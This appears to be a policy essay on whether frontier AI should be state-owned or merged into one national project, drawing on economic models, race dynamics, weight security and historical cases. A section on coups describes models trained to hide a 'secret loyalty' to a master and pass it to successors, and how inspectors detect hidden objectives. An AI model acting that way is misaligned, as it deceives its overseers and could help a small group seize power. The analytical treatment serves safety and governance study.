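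The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research. They found a much weaker effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales do not seem to have made the reactors more dangerous. Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019) also links market reforms to large gains in reactor reliability in the United States and Canada, but finds modest gains or none elsewhere.

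These studies do not directly test state ownership, because the American sellers were mostly private utilities with regulated prices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supervised every reactor before and after the sales. The studies show that strict supervision and a strong profit motive can coexist, at least where an accident would also cost the owner a lot of money.

Pollution and drinking-water rules allow a more direct comparison, because American regulators apply them to both public and private owners. Konisky and Teodoro compared more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), and found weaker compliance among the public ones. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely to violate the Clean Air Act, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply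 with environmental regulations* (2015). Konisky and Teodoro argue that the usual penalties have less effect on public agencies, which also have more reason to fight regulators through political channels.

Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, found a similar difference in drinking water, where public systems committed more health-related violations than private ones but fewer monitoring and reporting violations. Inspectors can measure contamination, so these results fit the Stockholm evidence. Private owners often do well when a rule covers the danger, and the greater worry is about dangers left out of the rules.

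Governments are not always more careful with unfamiliar dangers either. Megginson and Netter describe a study of 35 government-funded and 57 private expeditions to the Arctic between 1818 and 1909. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while most of the ships and lives lost were on the government-funded ones. The difference remained after the researcher accounted for each expedition's aims and leader's experience. But Arctic explorers risked mainly their own lives, whereas an AI developer can endanger people who have no say in its decisions.

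### What if the government is not benevolent?

The main version of the 1997 model assumes that officials want what is best for society. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, the result depends on the officials' motives. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company that expects a secure contract can pay a larger bribe than a public manager whom the government can replace. A politician who wants the support of public-sector unions keeps too much in public ownership.

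With AI, the more likely problem is a government in a hurry to stay ahead of China. But in the worked example, if the harm is 3.5√e and officials ignore it completely, public ownership still produces a surplus of 1.75, compared with zero under private ownership. A public manager gains too little from cutting costs to do much of it, which limits the harm.

A crash programme would remove that protection. If officials ignored the harm and got their managers to cut costs as hard as a private owner would, the surplus would fall to −1.25, well below the private result. The example treats *e* as effort to save money, but effort to save time works the same way. A state laboratory under orders to beat a rival would therefore lose much of public ownership's advantage in the model.

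Owning a company also lets officials use it for other purposes. The R Street Institute, which opposes state control of AI, quotes OECD reports that state-owned firms suffer from political interference and remain open to patronage. It adds that the steel plant the Trump administration kept open with its golden share was unprofitable.

### How licences and liability narrow the gap

In the model, a private owner cuts costs too far because it loses nothing when the cuts cause harm. Licensing and liability can give the owner a financial reason to avoid that harm without a change of ownership.

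A licence can forbid the most harmful shortcuts, for example by setting a minimum level of security for model weights. If it reduced the harm done by the remaining shortcuts from 3.5√e to 2√e, the surplus under private ownership in the worked example would rise from 0 to 3, compared with 2.2 under public ownership with the same rule. Tsoy also finds that minimum safety rules raise investment in safety, but warns that strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive a developer out of the market.

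Liability makes the owner pay for some of the harm. If a developer had to pay for half of it, the private surplus in the 3.5√e case would rise from 0 to about 2.3. Paying for slightly more than a third would match public ownership. These figures leave out the cost of inspectors and courts, which would reduce the gain. Liability works best here if the developer has to pay whether or not it was careless, because a court then only needs to establish the damage and its cause, not how much testing would have been enough.

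Both tools depend on enforcement. The company Esmor ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. Its contract required training for guards, but Esmor did not provide enough, and the agency did not do all it could to enforce the terms. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

Better rules might also have prevented the deaths in Stockholm. IFN's *Procure Better*, a project led by Tyrefors, is examining whether stricter contracts and more expert officials can fix the quality problem in the city's private ambulances. If they can, the case for public ownership will look weaker in other services too, as long as officials can work out what to ask for.

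Writing good rules for AI is harder because the technology changes quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that the government authorise several private oversight bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. These bodies could probably update their standards faster than Congress can pass a law. But they might attract developers by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw their authority.

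#### When the damage is too large to pay for

Trout considers which developers could pay for a disaster costing about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay, but Trout thought many AI start-ups would go bankrupt. Trout used figures from early 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion. At its 2026 valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic could probably raise $20 billion, but not enough to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

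Insurance does not currently fill the gap. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the worst things an AI model might help to cause. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, ideally from a specialised mutual insurer owned by the few leading developers it covers. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea.

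Even compulsory cover has a limit. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) studied the American nuclear scheme when it required about $660 million of cover. An operator with capped liability has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap, so nuclear regulators also require safety measures in advance.

Public ownership still has one advantage over both tools, because an owner can respond to a danger nobody foresaw without first finding a rule that covers it. But the government can acquire that power over a few decisions without buying the company. An emergency power to stop a dangerous model, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, would let officials act before the developer had broken any rule. Hart and colleagues wanted the state to be able to dismiss a suspect general for much the same reason. Without its own experts to recognise the danger, the government would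 still have to rely on the developer to report it.

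## Would a single government project make AI less dangerous?

Public ownership and a single project are separate ideas. A government could own three competing laboratories, and private companies could merge into one without the state buying any of them. Most plans for a national AI project combine the two ideas. Supporters expect the state to guard model weights better, domestic rivals to stop racing each other, and officials to be more patient than investors. Critics dispute each claim and add that whoever ran the only project would hold too much power. No country has run such a project, so all the evidence is indirect.

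### Would the state guard the weights better?

AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. A developer at level 5 could plausibly resist the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The two people are anonymous, but their account fits the low rating that AI companies received in 2024.

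IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes closing the gap with a rapid national effort to reach level 5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre designed to that standard. The design splits the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, to make model weights harder to smuggle out. It protects models that have finished training and does not require the state to own the building.

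Companies have reasons to hold back on security. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli article on the same reviews, warns that stronger protection could cost them a great deal. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and note that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. A company that adopted all these measures alone would fall behind its competitors. A merger would remove that problem, but so would a rule that required every developer to adopt the same measures.

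Spies could steal the research ideas behind a model as well as its weights. RAND researchers identified 44 ways to obtain these ideas, and found them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. In a merged project, one well-placed spy could learn the best methods of every former competitor, much as Klaus Fuchs learned the design of the atomic bomb.

A foreign company can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in. Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. The agencies accused six firms based in China of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation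 Attacks* (2026). Guards and vetting would do little against this, because the copying happens through ordinary use. A state project could stop it by refusing outside customers, but that would also deny everyone else the benefits of the model.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research nonprofit Forethought, accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because attackers would have fewer security systems to target and more money could be spent on each. But China would want the project's model weights more and might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought therefore thinks merging projects is more likely to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

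Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Merging the developers into one project would therefore make a theft less likely unless the project's annual risk were more than about four times that of each developer. However, a thief who robbed the merged project would get the combined work of all five, while one who robbed the weakest developer might get a model that was already out of date.

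The American government's security record gives reason for doubt. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. A year later a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and in 2017 criminals and states used one of them in attacks that shut down hospitals and shipping. There is good evidence that AI companies need government help, but no evidence that the government would protect one project of its own better than it could protect several private ones.

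### Would merging the developers end the race?

The best-known argument that competition makes AI dangerous is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

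A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1, and does not mind who wins if *e* is 0.

Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins one time in *n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a further risk ε of disaster, but this matters only in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

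(s × e)/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero once μ is at least e × n. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled how teams behave when they know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because the second team could overtake a more careful leader.

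The table applies their formulas to races where μ is 2. The percentages show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Fewer teams means less danger in every column. But more teams can be safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because five teams are less likely to produce a weak winner that took big risks.

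Suppose four American developers and one Chinese developer know one another's strength, and enmity is 0.5. In the model, the risk is then 45%. If a national project merges the American developers and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 23%. But if both sides see the merger as preparation for war and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 42%, and nearly all the benefit is lost. The model cannot predict whether the merger would raise enmity.

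The model also leaves out regulation. If every team had to keep *s* at 0.8 or above, the risk could not exceed 20% however many teams took part. An American regulator could impose that minimum only on American companies, but merging those companies would not bind a Chinese one either. The model's case for merging is therefore strongest where domestic regulation fails. Forethought thinks the government could probably regulate the worst effects of domestic racing, though it admits that good rules are hard to write in such a new field.

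Competition can also make developers more careful, an effect the model leaves out. Developers examine each other's products for faults and publish safety research to look responsible. Teams inside a single project might still compete with each other.

#### How would China respond?

A larger American lead could reduce the danger, since a country that is far ahead can slow down at the critical moment without being overtaken. Pooling the developers' computers might produce such a lead. But Forethought lists several reasons this might not work. China might merge its own developers, the American project might become bureaucratic and less inventive, and it would be politically hard to pause a project that politicians had created to beat China.

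Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project for years, but Stalin's own programme stayed small until two weeks after Hiroshima, when he set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb. This suggests that a working weapon alarms a rival more than a project does, although the Soviet Union was fighting for survival during most of the war and had little to spare. China today has more freedom to respond early, but models and historical cases can't settle whether its leaders would.

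### Would rivals sabotage the project?

China might try to stop an American project instead of overtaking it. This is the main argument against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers.

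They picture the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. It would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. If the project succeeded, the United States could dictate terms to China, and if the project lost control of its AI, China would suffer along with everyone else. Since both outcomes threaten China's survival, the three expect China to act before the project is finished.

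They describe a series of possible attacks, in order of escalation. Spies would first identify the target. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model performed poorly for no apparent reason. A cyberattack could more openly disable the cooling system or a nearby power station. A missile strike on the data centre would be a late resort, and wider hostilities would be the last. Burying the data centre would be a poor defence, because construction could take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total and still leave the project open to insiders and hackers.

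Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power knows that the others can wreck its bid for dominance, so none of them attempts one. They think this standoff already exists and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what counts as a provocation, putting large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

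There is little evidence for this theory. Its main precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Stuxnet shows that covert sabotage of a guarded site is possible, but Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. The threat of sabotage also does not depend on ownership, since a private company about to build superintelligence might alarm Beijing just as much. Merging companies into a government project would mainly make the aim of building superintelligence more obvious and leave an attacker with one target instead of several.

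*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence by sabotage invites military escalation. It adds that the situation would become very dangerous if AI projects could withstand hacking and other covert attacks, since a rival could then stop them only with missiles. Barnett and Scher likewise think such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it.

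These conditions conflict with the other arguments for a single project. The level 5 security that would protect the weights from theft would also block covert sabotage, so the better the security, the more tempted a rival would be to use force. In the race model, danger is lowest when teams know nothing about each other's capability, but a stable standoff requires them to know a lot. Inspectors could ease this conflict by checking a project's precautions and the size of its training runs without revealing how good its models were, but nobody has yet shown that this would satisfy two hostile governments.

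### Can a government afford to wait?

A government can in principle stop developing a model for years because it has no shareholders, whereas a company that delays a model loses sales and may lose its investors. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months. Few private companies could have survived that long without their main business.

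But NASA had launched *Challenger* on a freezing morning even though its contractor's engineers had warned that the cold could make the rocket seals fail. The agency was under pressure to keep to the ambitious schedule it had promised, and it became patient only after the disaster. A project meant to beat China would face much stronger pressure to move fast.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a more encouraging example from the Manhattan Project. Some physicists feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the calculated risk was lower. The figure comes from an interview he gave years later, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to tolerate more risk in an AI race, where they might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing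 control if the alternative were falling behind.

The physicists could calculate their risk, but nobody knows how to calculate the risk from AI. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore want a state project to spend heavily from the start on finding out how hard it is to control systems more capable than people. Tests would trigger a report well before a model reached the level at which work had to stop, so officials would have time to decide. The project's leaders would also have to keep the option of giving up the race if they found strong evidence that they could not win it safely. These rules are sensible, but they work only if the leaders want to hear bad news.

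Secrecy makes it easier for leaders to ignore bad news. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford released a large cloud of radioactive iodine over eastern Washington to test methods of detecting Soviet plants. Residents did not find out until 1986. The weapons laboratories and factories had no outside inspector for most of the Cold War, and the Energy Department now estimates that cleaning up their sites will cost more than $500 billion.

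Hanford is the strongest historical evidence in this part of the dispute because it was a secret government programme that used dangerous technology and competed with a foreign power. Private companies have also hidden dangers, including those of asbestos and tobacco, but journalists, courts and competitors could eventually obtain their records, whereas Hanford's secrecy was protected by law. A single AI project would also employ most of the people who could recognise a mistake. Forethought counts rival developers among the main checks on malpractice because they have both the expertise to spot it and a reason to expose it.

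### What one project would do to the balance of power

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The argument has three premises. First, a merger removes competitors, so the project gathers more resources and nobody else can match its technical knowledge. Second, a monopoly has less reason to sell its best models, which leaves everyone outside it weaker. Third, one project would become closer to the White House than several would, because there is only one president and officials have limited time for each developer. The state and the project would then increase each other's power instead of checking it.

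Forethought concludes from these premises that centralising is "probably net bad". It calls this a best guess on a very unclear question and says it could be wrong because, for example, several projects might be impossible to secure, rules on domestic racing might fail, or China might not speed up much. Forethought's researchers also put the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10%, lower than many others do. A reader who thinks that danger is much greater could accept every premise and still prefer a single project.

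They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs would push the industry towards fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from advanced AI were more than double the cost of developing it, two projects could split the market and both make money. They think how well projects are run matters more than whether there is one or several.

#### How could AI help someone seize power?

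*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst outcome, in which a small group uses AI to take over a country. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so those chips might provide the equivalent of between 1 million and 10 billion expert workers. This figure is very uncertain because the brain estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

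They identify three dangers:

- *Singular loyalty*: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Even dictators have always needed other people, who could refuse an order.
- *Secret loyalty*: someone trains a model to appear lawful while it serves a hidden master. If that model helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people keep the best systems for themselves and use them to outwit everyone else.

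A single project would make hidden loyalties in AI models harder to detect and more dangerous. Nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models, and the AI systems checking them inside might share the same loyalties. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a single corrupted model could reach every weapon. If several developers had similarly capable systems, one company's systems could be used to check another's. Davidson and colleagues add that having several developers would not remove the danger, because a chief executive or a president could still misuse one developer's systems.

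Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Soldiers have often refused to join coups, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry one out. Researchers have also trained models to hide their aims. In one exercise that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. This suggests that inspectors need access to a project's internal information. Whether AI could enable a coup remains a matter of judgement, because nobody has built the systems the scenario requires.

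### Are unaccountable companies the greater danger?

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman fears the companies more. His October column for *Zeteo* begins with a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product does not legalise smaller harms, and California's law on catastrophic risk uses similar figures. His larger complaint is that the companies are helping to write their own rules.

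Ackerman also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He points out that people outside the companies cannot tell whether such warnings are honest or meant to impress investors. In his view, either answer disqualifies the companies, because their private owners are gambling with everyone's lives if the warnings are true and are frauds if they are false.

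Ackerman (2026) explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he would pay the owners nothing, after readers took the column for a bailout plan. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the legal means of confiscation. But the act no longer allows seizures, and the Constitution requires compensation. His argument about accountability does not depend on these legal errors.

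There is some evidence for Ackerman's diagnosis. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board existed to put the public interest above profit, but it could not enforce its most important decision. Other writers agree with Ackerman about the problem but not the solution. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, warns that a few giant companies could absorb much of the economy and then either take over governments or fall under their control. He wants strict limits on how powerful AI systems may become, whoever owns them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) calls the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI, but rejects a state stake in the companies as the answer.

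David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, warns against "Central Government AI". In 2025 he said he worried less about a robot uprising than about an Orwellian AI that distorts its answers to suit whoever is in power. He has an investor's interest in keeping the industry private, but a similar fear appears on the socialist left. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership does not guarantee democracy and that elites could keep control of a nationalised industry.

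Ackerman and Sacks both fear that a few people will control powerful AI with nobody able to stop them, but they disagree about which people would be easier to stop. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. However, a chief executive has no police or army, and courts, regulators and competitors can all act against a company. A government project would give the most powerful AI to the only organisation that may lawfully use force within the country. That makes the government the more dangerous owner in the worst case, even if companies abuse their power more often in small ways. This is a judgement, and the record of governments and companies so far does not prove it.

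### Which safeguards would survive military command?

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need it to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, they recommend a partnership with private companies over nationalisation, with several safeguards from the start. A military chain of command would not affect all these safeguards in the same way.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Effect of military command |
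|---|---|---|
| Oversight by Congress and the courts | Lets people outside the project find and stop abuse | Harder, because few lawmakers see the most secret programmes |
| Several independent AI suppliers | Keeps one corrupted model from reaching every system | Little effect, though a full merger would remove the suppliers |
| Limits on use at home | Keeps AI weapons and surveillance away from citizens and politics | Mixed, because the law restricts the army but allows exceptions |
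| Published rules for model behaviour | Shows outsiders what a model will refuse to do | Harder, because the rules would reveal military plans |
| Divided control of AI weapons | Denies any one person enough force for a coup | Hardest, because orders flow down from one commander |

Congressional oversight is weaker for secret military work than for most other government work. For the most sensitive programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the leaders of a few committees, who cannot discuss what they hear with colleagues or take it to outside experts. Congress could write wider access into the law that created the project, but it would have to do so at the start, while it still controlled the money and before the project became indispensable.

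The armed forces already partly have the safeguard of *several suppliers*, since they have agreements with several AI companies for their classified networks. Davidson and colleagues warn that the number of contractors can be misleading, because if three drone makers all build on one company's model, that model is still a single point of failure. This safeguard conflicts much more with merging the developers than with having the military lead the project. As a compromise, a single project could train the base model and license several companies to adapt and sell it, but their versions would all inherit any loyalty hidden in the original.

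*Limits on domestic use* have a long history in American law. An act of 1878 generally bars the army from enforcing civilian law, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops against unrest. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a stricter rule that would ban any use of fully autonomous weapons against citizens at home. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and they could refuse. Military leaders would probably reply that existing law is enough, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic insisted on its surveillance limits.

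*Published rules* would state what a model must refuse, such as helping someone break the law or plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, but no army would publish its targeting instructions. Davidson and colleagues would accept a censored public version if several bodies, including lawmakers from every major party, could read the full text. Outsiders would then have to trust those readers, much as they trust the committees that oversee spying.

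*Divided control* is hardest to reconcile with an army because military orders are meant to travel quickly from the top. But the traditional chain of command is also a safeguard, because a general who wants to seize the capital needs colonels and captains who agree to help. Davidson and colleagues would preserve this safeguard by putting each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, or by requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups. Either rule would slow the weapons down in battle, and an army that feared it was losing to a faster enemy would want to drop the rule.

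Davidson and colleagues admit that a president determined to seize power could try to remove any of these protections. Protections are harder to remove when someone else controls them, such as a court, a legislature or a rival company with its own models. Forethought similarly argues that a single project could promise to share its models and let outsiders inspect them, but its leaders could later change their minds, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling its best models to survive.
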